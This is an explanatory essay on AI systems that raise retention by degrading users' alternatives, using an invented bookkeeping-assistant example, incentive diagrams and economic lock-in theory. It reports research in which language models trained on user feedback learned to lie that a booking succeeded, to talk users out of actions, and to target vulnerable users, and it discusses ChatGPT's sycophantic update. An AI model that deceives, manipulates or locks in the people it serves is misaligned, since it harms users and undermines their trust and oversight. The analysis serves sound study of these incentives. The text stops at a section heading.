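# AI systems that succeed by making the alternatives to them worse

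## What an outside option is and how a system can degrade it

An outside option is the best thing a person or organisation could do without a particular supplier, employee or tool. A tenant's outside option might be the flat down the road, and a worker's might be a job with another employer. Economists use the idea to explain how two parties divide the gains from dealing with each other. It also applies to AI systems that succeed when people choose, keep or pay for them. Such a system can succeed by being useful, or because the alternatives have become worse, harder to reach or less trusted. The customer stays in both cases, so sales figures can't distinguish them.

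In an invented case, a joinery firm with nine staff uses a bookkeeping assistant built on a large language model to sort invoices, reconcile the bank account and draft the tax return. The firm is the principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf a system acts. The assistant is a learned system, meaning its behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training needs an objective, which is a number to increase. Here the maker counts each month in which the firm renews its subscription as a success, regardless of why it renewed, and adjusts the model towards whatever behaviour tends to come before renewals.

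The firm has other ways to handle its books. It could buy a rival product or hire a freelance bookkeeper. The office manager kept the accounts on a spreadsheet before the firm adopted the assistant and could do so again. The firm could also go without proper books for most of the year and hand an accountant a box of receipts in the spring. Its outside option is whichever of these would serve it best.

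### The margin and four ways to raise it

Leaving costs something too. The switching cost is what the principal loses in money, time, data or distress by moving to the outside option. Subtracting it gives the net outside option, and the distance between that and the value of staying is the margin:

m = V_in − (V_out − s)

V_in is the value of staying with the system, V_out the value of the outside option, and s the switching cost. The figures in this example are invented and are in pounds a month, with one-off costs spread over a year. The assistant is worth £1,000 to the firm and costs £100, so V_in is 900. The rival product would be worth 800 after its fee (V_out), but moving the ledgers and re-entering the rules for awkward suppliers would cost 150 (s). The net outside option is therefore 650, and V_in exceeds it by a margin of 250. After switching costs, the freelance bookkeeper is worth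 550, the office manager 400 and the box of receipts 100.

If the system is scored on renewal, a larger margin makes a good score more secure. Each change in this table adds £100 to the margin as the firm's owner sees it.

| Route | What happens (invented) | What moves | What the firm gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better system | The assistant makes fewer tax errors | V_in rises from 900 to 1,000 | £100 more value |
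| Worse alternative | The assistant stops recording details that the rival's reports rely on | V_out falls from 800 to 700 | A weaker fallback |
| Costlier exit | The assistant files everything under codes that nobody else can read | s rises from 150 to 250 | A weaker fallback |
| False belief | The assistant wrongly states that the rival mishandles tax | The owner's estimate of V_out falls from 800 to 700 | The same fallback, which the owner now avoids |

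Only the better system is an improvement. The other three rows are outside-option erosion, which is a fall in the net outside option, or in the principal's belief about it, that the system causes. If the assistant improves and the rival only looks worse by comparison, V_out is still 800 and nothing has eroded. A market that reduces choice on its own doesn't count as erosion either. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes "reduced optionality" among firms that build on AI, and traces most of it to the concentration of large models in a few companies. Those firms have a worse outside option, but their assistants did not cause it.

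Because the outside option is the best of several alternatives, damaging any one of them has a limited effect. Once the rival's net value drops to 550, the freelance bookkeeper is just as good, so making the rival worse no longer increases the margin. A more serious problem is that damage to a weaker alternative can go unnoticed. The office manager's skill could decay from a value of 400 to zero without changing the margin, because the rival and the freelancer are both worth more. The firm would discover the loss only when those two were gone.

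The same change can also improve a system and erode the user's outside option. An assistant that remembers the firm's habits is more useful and harder to leave. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) describes how a user who switches loses the tailored memory and has to teach the new system every preference again. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a year of remembered corrections adds £60 to V_in and £40 to s. The margin rises by £100, but only £60 of that comes from better service.

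### Why an unused alternative still matters

Even if the joinery firm never leaves, its outside option protects it by limiting how badly the maker can treat it. The firm pays £100 now and would do better with the rival if the fee rose above £350. The maker could therefore add £250 before losing the customer. That £250 equals the margin, so the margin measures how much worse the terms can get before the firm leaves.

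How far below that ceiling the fee settles depends on the theory of bargaining. A common approach, built on John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem, treats the outside option as what each side falls back on without a deal and splits the gain above it equally. If the assistant costs the maker next to nothing to run, the gain is £350 and the fee is half of that, £175. If the firm's net outside option falls by £100, the gain rises to £450 and the fee to £225.

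Binmore, Shaked and Sutton's *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) compares this method with an analysis of how strategic bargainers would play. That analysis predicts that an outside option affects the deal only if a bargainer would really take it, and the prediction performed well in their experiment. In the joinery firm's case, two equally patient bargainers with nowhere else to go would split the £1,000 evenly. The firm can get £650 elsewhere, more than the £500 from an even split, so its threat to leave is real and the maker has to match that offer by setting a fee of £350. Each pound of erosion then costs the firm a pound, until the net outside option falls to £500. Further erosion changes nothing, because the firm would not leave for less than £500.

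A nine-person joinery does not haggle with a software company, so the limit depends on the company's estimate of how many customers it would lose by raising its price.

Making it harder to leave can affect safety as well as price. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI vendor that chooses how much harm to prevent and a customer that chooses how closely to watch. Watching is worthwhile only if the customer can act on what it finds. In the model, evidence of harm lets the customer recover a fraction δ of its exposure, and a switching cost s, on the model's own scale, cuts that fraction to δ/(1 + s). Customers who cannot easily leave therefore watch less, so the vendor runs less risk of a penalty and prevents less harm.

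In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the chance of harm is 0.60 if the vendor does nothing. It is 0.37 when the switching cost, s, is 9, and 0.27 when s is 1. Burnat and Davidson chose the parameters, so the direction of the effect matters more than its size. Combining the lower switching cost with strong independent audits brings the harm to zero, even with no monitoring by the customer. A good outside option is therefore one protection among several, though it may be the main one for a small firm that no one audits.

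A dissatisfied customer can leave, or stay and complain. The economist Albert Hirschman gave these options their standard names, exit and voice. A supplier that loses customers learns that something is wrong but very little about what. It may not learn even that if unhappy customers move between equally poor suppliers, because each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones. Complaints give it more detail. Hirschman's 1970 book treated exit as generally free unless loyalty held the customer back. In a follow-up essay, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1980), he conceded that he had taken this too much for granted, since a firm that has spent time and money training a specialised supplier must do so again with the next one. The joinery firm has done much the same with its assistant, correcting it month after month about which timber merchant includes delivery in the invoice.

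Whether voice (complaining) can make up for a poor exit is disputed. In some formal models in political science, complaints have no force unless the complainer could leave. Critics answer that people with no way out have the most reason to organise. The #Keep4o protest gives the critics some support. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to its predecessor, GPT-4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from 381 accounts on X. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days of removing it.

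It is not a clean test, though. Some of the protesters were plainly considering exit ("Maybe it's time I get used to Gemini", one wrote, meaning Google's competing model). They also complained as a crowd, while a joinery firm with a problem in its ledger would be complaining alone.

Exit and voice both depend on what the customer knows. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) notes that users of AI services typically cannot see the configurations that determine the output and have to infer changes from how the service behaves. Beliefs about the alternatives can be even less accurate. *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options* (Jäger, Roth and colleagues, 2024) compared what German workers thought they could earn elsewhere with objective benchmarks. Workers whose pay would change by 10% if they moved expected a change of 1%, because they anchored on their current wage.

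The consequence is the same as if the better jobs did not exist. Nina Roussille, one of the economists, explained in MIT's *Study finds workers misjudge wage markets* that underpaid workers who do not know they could earn more stay put, so their employers feel no pressure to raise wages. Workers can anchor this way without being deceived by an employer. Likewise, if the joinery's owner underrates the rival product, that error alone is not evidence that the assistant misled the owner.

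### Pursued and by-product erosion

Firms discipline a human bookkeeper partly by being able to end the contract. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) finds this power very hard to apply to AI agents, in part because they do not necessarily have a human agent's interests or motivations. Scoring an AI system on whether customers renew restores some of the discipline, because training then discourages conduct that drives customers away. But it can also reward the system for making customers' alternatives worse, since that too can lead them to renew.

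In *Management Entrenchment*, Shleifer and Vishny (1989) analyze the human version of this behavior, in which a chief executive spends the company's money on projects that only he can run well. They note that the same logic applies to anyone who values a job. In one of their examples, a secretary uses the employer's resources to become irreplaceable by designing a filing system that nobody else can follow.

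In the model, a manager invests an amount I, which the company cannot get back, at a cost of p per unit. Profit is a·B(I) − p·I under the incumbent and b·B(I) − p·I under the best replacement, where B rises with I at a slowing rate and a is larger than b because the incumbent is better at this kind of project. The cost is the same in both cases, so the difference in profit is (a − b)·B(I), which grows as I rises. The manager's pay rises with that difference.

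The company does best where a·B′(I) = p, where the last pound invested earns back exactly one pound under the incumbent. At that point one more pound leaves profit under the incumbent roughly flat but lowers profit under the replacement. This widens the gap between the two, so the manager keeps investing. Within the model, only the manager's own shareholding limits this, because it loses value as the waste grows. If the manager has no shares, the gap keeps growing with I and someone outside has to step in. Shleifer and Vishny expect a board or a hostile acquirer to do so eventually.

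A renewal score resembles the pay of a manager with no shares, because both can rise with the margin and neither includes a term for the firm's welfare. But a manager can see the gap and plan around it, whereas training reinforces whatever conduct happened to precede renewals and may never encounter conduct that erodes the outside option. Formal incentive analysis can establish whether an objective rewards such erosion, but experiments are needed to find out whether a trained system does it.

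Pursued erosion happens because it raises the system's score, and would stop if it no longer did. By-product erosion follows from using the system and would happen even if it didn't raise the score. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything. For example, after two years with the assistant, the office manager can no longer reconcile a bank account. This erosion is a by-product if the assistant delivers finished ledgers without explanation because users skip explanations. It is pursued if training removed the explanations because firms whose staff understood their ledgers cancelled more often. The ledgers and the office manager's loss of skill would be the same in either case.

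Shleifer and Vishny faced this problem with executives. A railway executive who invests heavily in railways may be trying to become harder to replace, or may just like railways. They admit that the second explanation would be extremely difficult to reject from data, because it amounts to saying that managers like whatever they are seen to do. With software, unlike with executives, a tester can change what the score rewards and see whether the behavior changes too.

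Without that kind of test, it is hard to separate causes. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports that among people assigned to daily personal conversations with an AI, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. The paper attributes the general drift towards AI support both to the technology's intrinsic advantages, such as reliable availability, and to a business model that favours agreeable, flattering systems. The percentages don't show how much each contributed. They also don't show whether the participants' human relationships got worse or only looked worse by comparison, and the latter would not be erosion.

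### The maker and the model

The maker of a system can raise the margin without the model, because the maker sets the prices, writes the contract and designs the interface. *Imposing AI* (2025) describes how hard it is to leave a platform that will not export data in an open format, and links this lock-in to price rises that companies justify with new AI features. Its example is Microsoft 365, for which Microsoft announced increases in January 2025 of 30% for family subscriptions and 43% for personal ones. If the maker of the bookkeeping assistant removes the export button, that is the maker's choice, and it would make leaving just as hard even if the model were completely honest. If the button is there but the assistant answers questions about it with discouraging half-truths, the conduct is the model's, whether or not anyone at the company wanted it.

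The maker also chose the objective, so it is still responsible for what the model learned. Investigators can look for the maker's part in price lists, contracts and screens, and for the rest in the model's outputs under varied conditions. Users would struggle to do this themselves. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, one participant suspected that the platform was partly responsible for a companion's pull towards more chatting, but still came to see the situation from the companion's point of view.

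These distinctions limit what any one piece of evidence can establish. A high renewal rate at the joinery firm is compatible with every row of the table. Testing the office manager without the assistant could reveal a weaker fallback, but not whether the renewal score contributed to it. A false statement about the rival product in a transcript is conduct by the model and could mislead the owner, but it may be a mistake. Calling it pursued requires evidence that such statements become rarer when they no longer make the owner more likely to keep the assistant.

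## Checking whether an objective rewards worse alternatives

Before testing a system for pursued erosion, an investigator can work out on paper whether its score would reward erosion. If damage to the alternatives cannot change the score, the score cannot be the reason for the damage, and any harm is a by-product. The usual tool is a causal influence diagram, which shows a decision, the things it affects and the score it should raise. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved when such a diagram allows an incentive to control a particular thing and when it rules one out.

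### Reading an incentive off a diagram

The drawing consists of nodes connected by arrows that never form a loop. A decision node stands for what the system does, a utility node for its score, and structure nodes for anything else that matters, such as a customer's opinion. An arrow means one thing directly affects another. An arrow into the decision node means the system has that information when it acts.

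Everitt and colleagues' results cover only diagrams with a single decision, but that decision can be the choice of a policy, meaning a complete rule for what to do in each situation. A year of the bookkeeping assistant's conduct can therefore count as one decision.

One of their examples is a recommender that picks posts for a user and earns its score from clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, since people click on what interests them. They also affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect clicks. To find out whether the recommender has an incentive to control those opinions, imagine that everything stays as it would be under the best policy, except that the opinions are what some other choice of posts would have made them. If the expected number of clicks changes, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinions, because controlling them is a means to a better score.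 In symbols, U is the score and X_d is the value that X would take after decision d. The incentive on X exists when, for every optimal policy, some d gives

E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

with both expectations taking account of what the system has observed.

An analyst can find the candidates without calculating these expectations. A single-decision diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path, a chain of arrows that all point the same way, runs from the decision through X to the score. "Allows" means that at least one set of numbers fits the arrows and produces the incentive, so no numbers can produce it if the path is missing. The effect could still be zero when the path exists, and the diagram doesn't show which of two incentives is stronger. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that someone has to know the causal links before drawing them.

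An objective gives a system no incentive to change X if X does not affect the score, even if every optimal policy damages X as a side effect.

### Three scores for one bookkeeping assistant

The assistant's conduct in the joinery firm affects at least four things: the quality of its own entries, how well a rival product could work from the firm's records, the cost of switching, and what the owner believes about the rival. These effects are the same whatever the maker decides to reward, but that decision determines which of them influence the score.

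Suppose the maker scores task accuracy by paying an accountant to compare a sample of entries with the original invoices. The assistant's conduct can then affect its score only through the entries it makes. It could still make the ledgers unreadable to a rival, but doing so would not raise its score.

When the score is contract renewal, all four things affect it by influencing the owner's decision to renew. The maker wants the assistant to influence that decision through its own entries. The other three influences correspond to the three kinds of erosion: making the alternative worse, making it harder to leave, and creating a false belief.

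The third possible score is accuracy relative to a rival. Each month the maker runs the rival product on the firm's new invoices and past ledgers, and scores the assistant on the difference in accuracy between the two products. The difference grows when the assistant makes better entries, and also when its ledgers cause the rival to make errors. Switching costs and the owner's beliefs don't affect this score, because the owner plays no part in the comparison.

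| What the assistant can affect | Task accuracy | Contract renewal | Accuracy relative to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of its own entries | Path to the score | Path to the score | Path to the score |
| What a rival can do with the firm's records | No path | Path to the score | Path to the score |
| Cost of moving | No path | Path to the score | No path |
| Owner's belief about the rival | No path | Path to the score | No path |

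Small changes in measurement can change the table's entries. If the maker saves the accountant's fee and measures "accuracy" by how often the office manager corrects an entry, the assistant can score higher by weakening the manager's skill, since a manager who can no longer spot mistakes makes fewer corrections. If the rival works from a fixed set of test ledgers that the assistant has never touched, the assistant can no longer raise its relative score by making the rival worse. An investigator has to trace how each score is produced, because a metric's name is a poor guide.

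In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) design objectives that cut unwanted paths. They note that cutting a path makes a system safe only if the thing the path runs through is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable thing to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives fumbling. An office manager's bookkeeping skill may be less stable, since it can fade with disuse even if no score rewards the loss.

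### The same score by two routes

A worked example shows why an open path matters. The numbers are invented, and the units are arbitrary units of value rather than pounds. The chance that a user stays is the logistic function of the margin, an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle:

P(stay) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m = V_in − (V_out − s)

At the start, the system and the alternative are equally good, with V_in = V_out = 5 and no switching cost. The margin is therefore zero, and the user is as likely to leave as to stay. Raising the chance of staying to 88% takes a margin of 2. The system can gain that margin by improving itself, which takes 4 units of effort per unit of margin, or by worsening the net outside option, which takes 1.

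| | Improve the system | Erode the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Value of staying | 7 | 5 |
| Net outside option | 5 | 3 |
| Margin | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of staying | 88% | 88% |
| Effort | 8 | 2 |
| Margin if the value of staying later falls to 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Chance of staying after that fall | 27% | 73% |

A retention score is the same for both columns until the system gets worse. Then a user with an intact alternative will probably leave and get 5 elsewhere. A user with an eroded alternative will probably stay and get 4, which is sensible because leaving would bring only 3.

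If the maker can measure erosion well enough to penalize each unit of it, doing so can reverse the choice. Each unit of erosion then costs 1 plus the penalty, while each unit of improvement costs 4, so improvement costs less once the penalty exceeds 3. With a penalty of 3.5, two units of erosion cost 9 and two units of improvement cost 8.

That clean switch depends on constant costs. Suppose instead that each further step is harder than the last, so that improving by a units costs 2a² and eroding by e units costs e²/2. Two units still cost 8 by improvement alone or 2 by erosion alone. The cheapest way to reach a margin of 2 is now to combine 0.4 units of improvement with 1.6 of erosion, because at that point the next small step costs the same either way. A penalty of 3 per unit of erosion only reduces the erosion from 1.6 units to 1, and eliminating it takes a penalty of 8 per unit.

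The example also fixes the margin at 2. A system that can accept a smaller margin might respond to the penalty by doing nothing. Near m = 0, each unit of margin adds about 25 percentage points to the chance that the user stays. Since each unit of margin gained through improvement takes 4 units of effort, improving is worthwhile only if keeping the user is worth more than 16. Below that value, a heavy penalty on erosion reduces erosion but leaves the product as mediocre as before.

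For a trained model, "effort" can mean how much training it takes to produce the behaviour. That depends on how rarely the behaviour appears in the model's outputs at first and how much the model has to change before it appears often.

### How training gets there without a plan

Reinforcement learning rates a model's responses with a reward signal and makes highly rated responses more likely. For example, the assistant might happen to warn vaguely, in one of every 200 conversations about exporting data, that records sometimes go missing. If the firms that see the warning renew slightly more often, training makes the warning slightly more common, which gives the next round more examples to reinforce. This can happen even if the model has no information that a rival exists.

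Renewals are a weak signal for this purpose, though, because each one follows hundreds of conversations and nothing shows which of them influenced it. Feedback on individual messages, such as a thumbs-up, ties reward much more closely to what the system did.

A maker can also reward erosion without training on renewals. It might produce several versions of the assistant, give each to a small group of customers and release the version that most of them return to. If one version happens to make leaving harder, this selection can favour it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this effect on a small scale, beginning with a recommender that is scored on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users until they are easier to predict.

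Krueger and colleagues say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise performance. It is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would come to perform the behaviour at above-chance rates, and pursued if the learner actually does so. A path in a causal influence diagram shows only that the incentive may be present.

In one test, Krueger and colleagues had a learner repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowered its present reward by half a point and raised its next reward by a full point. The learner was trained to maximise only its present reward, so it should never have cooperated, and ordinary learners almost never did. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts the settings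 of all of them. With this addition, the learners often cooperated. The reward had not changed, but the selection process favoured learners whose earlier cooperation had raised their later scores.

Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, settled into cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even without an outer loop performing selection. According to Krueger and colleagues, this happened because a learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so cooperation appears to coincide with good rewards.

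Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which showing an article always increases a user's interest in that topic, and users who dislike what they see drift away. Population-based training made predictions more accurate and changed the user base faster. The extra change appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weaker learners could not exploit the opportunity. Because the simulation was built so that users would change, the finding is about how much selection increased that change. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from the effects of its own earlier actions, worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

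A company that compares chatbot versions by return visits is running a similar outer loop, but a much weaker one, because it chooses among only a handful of candidates a few times a year. Krueger and colleagues expected more failures with larger populations and more frequent selection, and found them.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues argued in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that a recommender with a long horizon has an incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. To measure the shift, they approximated how preferences would have developed without the recommender by using one that picks items at random. They then asked how much of a recommender's engagement would remain if users still had the preferences they would have developed without it.

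On this measure, in simulation, a recommender trained over a long horizon did 35% worse than a short-sighted one. The short-sighted one did 40% worse than a recommender that Carroll and colleagues penalised for shifting preferences. So a short horizon reduced the influence but didn't remove it. Carroll and colleagues noted at the time that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence recommenders have in practice. The random baseline is also debatable, since few people's tastes develop by looking at random items. Anyone measuring outside-option erosion faces the same difficulty, because the comparison is with an alternative the user never took.

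### Training on the user's approval

Experiments with language models are closer to the case of the bookkeeping assistant. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked for help with a booking, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. Over a few rounds of training, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

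The model also learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. When Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the first model stopped lying and turned to discouraging users instead. Users who are lied to about a ticket will find out at the airport, but users who are talked out of a trip may never realize they were manipulated. Raising doubts about the weather is more like the discouraging half-truth about an export button than like the lie about a ticket.

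In a second setting, which imitated therapy, only 2% of users were vulnerable, meaning that they rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and behaved well with everyone else. An average over all users would hardly show the harmful behaviour, and standard benchmarks for flattery and toxicity often missed it too. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the behaviour but improved the benchmark scores.

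Williams and colleagues also gave a model trained this way a private scratchpad. Its written reasoning almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, though such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. An investigator who searches transcripts for a stated plan to keep the customer could therefore find none, even if the score produced the behaviour.

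The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble. They found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but those are also small by current standards. They did not measure anyone's outside option. The models got better ratings by changing what users believed or did, and erosion would need the same mechanism applied to users' outside options.

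### Choosing ChatGPT versions by return visits

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that many complained, and the company withdrew it within days. The episode is useful because journalists and OpenAI have described how the company chose that version.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team. Engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT, kept the few that did best on intelligence and safety tests, and tried those on some users. Four employees said users preferred the responses of one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team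 responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) supports the outline of Hill and Valentino-DeVries's account. The company confirms that its user tests include "usage patterns" as well as ratings and side-by-side preferences, though it does not mention return rates by name. It also confirms that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, and that it launched the update because users who tried it seemed to like it, a decision it calls "the wrong call". The accounts also differ over the warning signs. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, the technical term for this kind of flattery, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had opened a Slack channel to discuss it.

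Training also contributed to the flattery. OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI therefore used user feedback both to train the candidates and to choose between them.

Return visits often show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to", as OpenAI says in defence of tracking them. But they also rise with the margin between ChatGPT and a user's alternatives, whether ChatGPT got better or the alternatives got worse. Flattery does not obviously make anyone's alternatives worse, so the HH episode demonstrates selection by retention rather than outside-option erosion. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a case closer to erosion, in which ChatGPT discouraged a teenager, who later died by suicide, from telling his family what he intended, but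 they do not connect that conduct to return rates.

The pressure to keep users coming back continued after the withdrawal. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that GPT-5, which flattered users less, was not connecting with them, and an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive had asked for "better use of user signals". Training on those signals had earlier given GPT-4o what one person who worked on it called a "wow" bump in daily use. Longer extracts of the article on a personal website add that early versions trained heavily on such signals improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. If so, usage rose for some reason other than those abilities. Warmth might be a real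 benefit, and it could explain the rise without any alternative getting worse.

OpenAI has also acted against the wishes of its most loyal users. In January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o the following month, despite renewed protests from users attached to the model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). By the company's count, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o daily.

### Why improvement may be the cheaper route

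The two-route example assumed that eroding the alternatives was easier than improving the system. A maker could reasonably object that the reverse is true, because a model trained mostly to do bookkeeping already has many ways to do it slightly better, while ways of hampering a rival may rarely appear in its outputs. Krueger and colleagues also point out that a model can have an incentive and not act on it, because the behaviour is too hard to learn or because another way of raising the score works better.

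The risk to reputation can make erosion less attractive. Suppose the lost renewals and bad reviews that follow discovery would be as bad as spending 12 units of effort. Two units of erosion then carry an expected burden of 2 plus 12 times the chance of discovery, against 8 for improvement, so improvement is the better choice once that chance passes one half. The joinery's accountant looks at the ledgers every spring and would probably ask why the categories make no sense, but a sly remark about the rival product is much harder to catch.

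Reputation also influences the company more reliably than it influences the model. Executives can worry about a scandal before it happens, but training responds only to consequences that reach its data. A customer who discovers the problem in March may cancel long after the company has finished scoring the conversations from October.

A short scoring period leaves out later effects, which can either weaken or strengthen the incentive to make alternatives worse. If scoring ends after a month, a system gains little by slowly accumulating private filing codes. But a discouraging remark can work within one conversation, and the score would miss the anger that follows its discovery. The deception that Williams and colleagues found emerged in conversations of one or two turns. When they tried longer horizons of up to ten steps, harmful behaviour did not clearly increase, which they attributed to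 unstable training. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* traced the flattery episode to too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help against flattery that users tire of. But it would also reward anything that makes users less able to leave over time, unless the measure distinguishes satisfied users from those who stay because they have no better alternative.

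Training for honesty most directly addresses false beliefs. A reliably honest assistant won't lie about the rival product or the export button, even if a renewal score would reward it for lying. But it could still file every invoice under codes that nobody else can read and never say anything false, so honesty has to include volunteering that the codes are a problem.

All of this affects how likely training is to exploit the paths from the assistant's conduct to the renewal score, but it doesn't remove them. A maker could reward renewals for years and only make the assistant better at tax.

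## How firms profit from customers who cannot easily leave

Companies were choosing between improving their products and making it harder for customers to leave long before anyone trained an AI model on customer renewals, and economists have learned much about when each choice is profitable. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) survey the theory in *Coordination and Lock-In*. They end up wary of lock-in but start with a case in which it costs the customer nothing.

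### Low prices first, high prices later

Some switching costs come from learning, and a customer who has learned both products can switch between them freely. Others are transactional, such as the cost of returning rented equipment, and recur with every switch.

In the simplest model, two identical makers compete for one customer over two periods, and neither can commit to a later price. Suppose that serving the joinery firm costs either maker £10 a period and that switching makers would cost the firm £3. (These figures are invented and separate from the earlier ones.) In the second period, the maker that lost the first contest will offer its product at cost, for £10. Accepting that offer would cost the firm £13 including the move, so its current supplier can charge just under £13 and keep the customer.

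That gives the supplier a profit of £3. Both makers expect this, so each is willing to lose up to £3 in the first period to win the firm, and competition pushes the first price down to £7. The firm then pays £13 in the second period, for a total of £20, the same as if switching had been free. In general, the two prices are c − s and c + s, where c is the cost of supply and s is the switching cost, so the total is 2c regardless of s.

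Even an owner who never thinks about the second period gets the low first price, because it comes from the makers' foresight.

In 2001, Britain's Office of Fair Trading dealt with an extreme version of this pattern. The drug company NAPP charged hospitals less than a tenth of what it charged in the follow-on market outside them. The regulator found that new competitors had great difficulty entering the hospital market, and it limited NAPP's outside price to five times the hospital price.

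Farrell and Klemperer call their simplest models misleading because, in practice, the early discount often fails to make up for the higher price later. If moving cost £15, the company would have to pay new customers £5 to join, which would attract people who take the money and leave. Companies may also spend their expected profits on advertising instead of discounts, so customers lose and the companies gain nothing. Even a discount that fully makes up for the later price can distort what people buy. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, gives the example of cheap printers with expensive ink, which lead people to buy a better printer than they need and then use it too little.

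Many companies also have to charge old and new customers the same price. A company with many captive customers then gains more from charging them a high price than from attracting new ones with a low price. Smaller competitors can win the new customers but are unlikely to win its existing ones. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs probably raise prices on balance. Klemperer concedes that there is little convincing evidence from real markets, though a few laboratory experiments also suggest that switching costs raise prices.

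Lower quality can also hurt a captive customer. The maker of the assistant could keep its fee the same but move the joinery firm to a cheaper, less careful model. A contract that fixes only the price doesn't prevent this.

### Raising the switching cost after the sale

In the two-period model, the switching cost stays the same throughout. Suppose instead that the firm signs up at £7 and its supplier then raises the cost of moving from £3 to £6. The other maker still offers £10, but moving would now cost the firm £16 in total, so the supplier can charge £16.

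| Cost of moving (invented figures) | First price | Later price | Firm pays | Supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £10 | £10 | £20 | £0 |
| £3 throughout | £7 | £13 | £20 | £0 |
| £6 throughout, known in advance | £4 | £16 | £20 | £0 |
| £3 at first, then £6 without warning | £7 | £16 | £23 | £3 |

A high switching cost does the firm no harm here if the makers know about it when they compete for the contract, because they bid the first price down to £4. In the last row, the firm loses £3 because the switching cost rose after the bidding. By then only one supplier can serve the firm without a switch, and the main limit on that supplier's price is the firm's outside option, which the supplier has made worse.

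It matters who fails to foresee the increase. If both makers expect to make leaving harder, they will cut their initial prices until the gain is gone, even if the owner suspects nothing. But suppose only one maker plans to do it. Its rival can't charge less than £7 initially without making a loss over the two periods. The maker with the plan undercuts that price by a penny, wins the unsuspecting owner and collects £16 later. An owner who knew what was coming would refuse to pay that maker more than £4 at the start.

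The maker of a system trained on renewals may not foresee the increase either. For example, training might teach the assistant to file invoices under private codes without the maker realizing that this makes its customers harder for rivals to win over. The maker won't offer a discount in return for a profit it doesn't expect. A year or two later, it might notice only that customers put up with price rises.

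In the table, the extra £3 passes from the firm to its supplier. Erosion also wastes resources if a better supplier appears and moving has become too expensive. Suppose the other maker's cost falls to £6 in the second period. When moving costs £3, the firm should move, because the new supply and the move together cost £9, against £10 for staying. When moving costs £6, the total rises to £12, so the firm stays with the less efficient supplier, which can now charge it almost £12.

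A company can try to profit from existing customers by restricting who can repair what they bought. According to Klemperer, Kodak tried to prevent independent firms from servicing its photocopiers. Owners who had expected a choice of repairers when they bought their machines couldn't then negotiate a lower purchase price. The US Supreme Court held that an independent repair firm could, in principle, prove that Kodak had illegally monopolised the market for servicing its copiers. Farrell and Klemperer warn that expensive repairs alone don't prove a problem, since a lower price for the machine may have compensated buyers. An investigator has to find out what buyers could have known when they bought.

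### Why companies choose incompatibility

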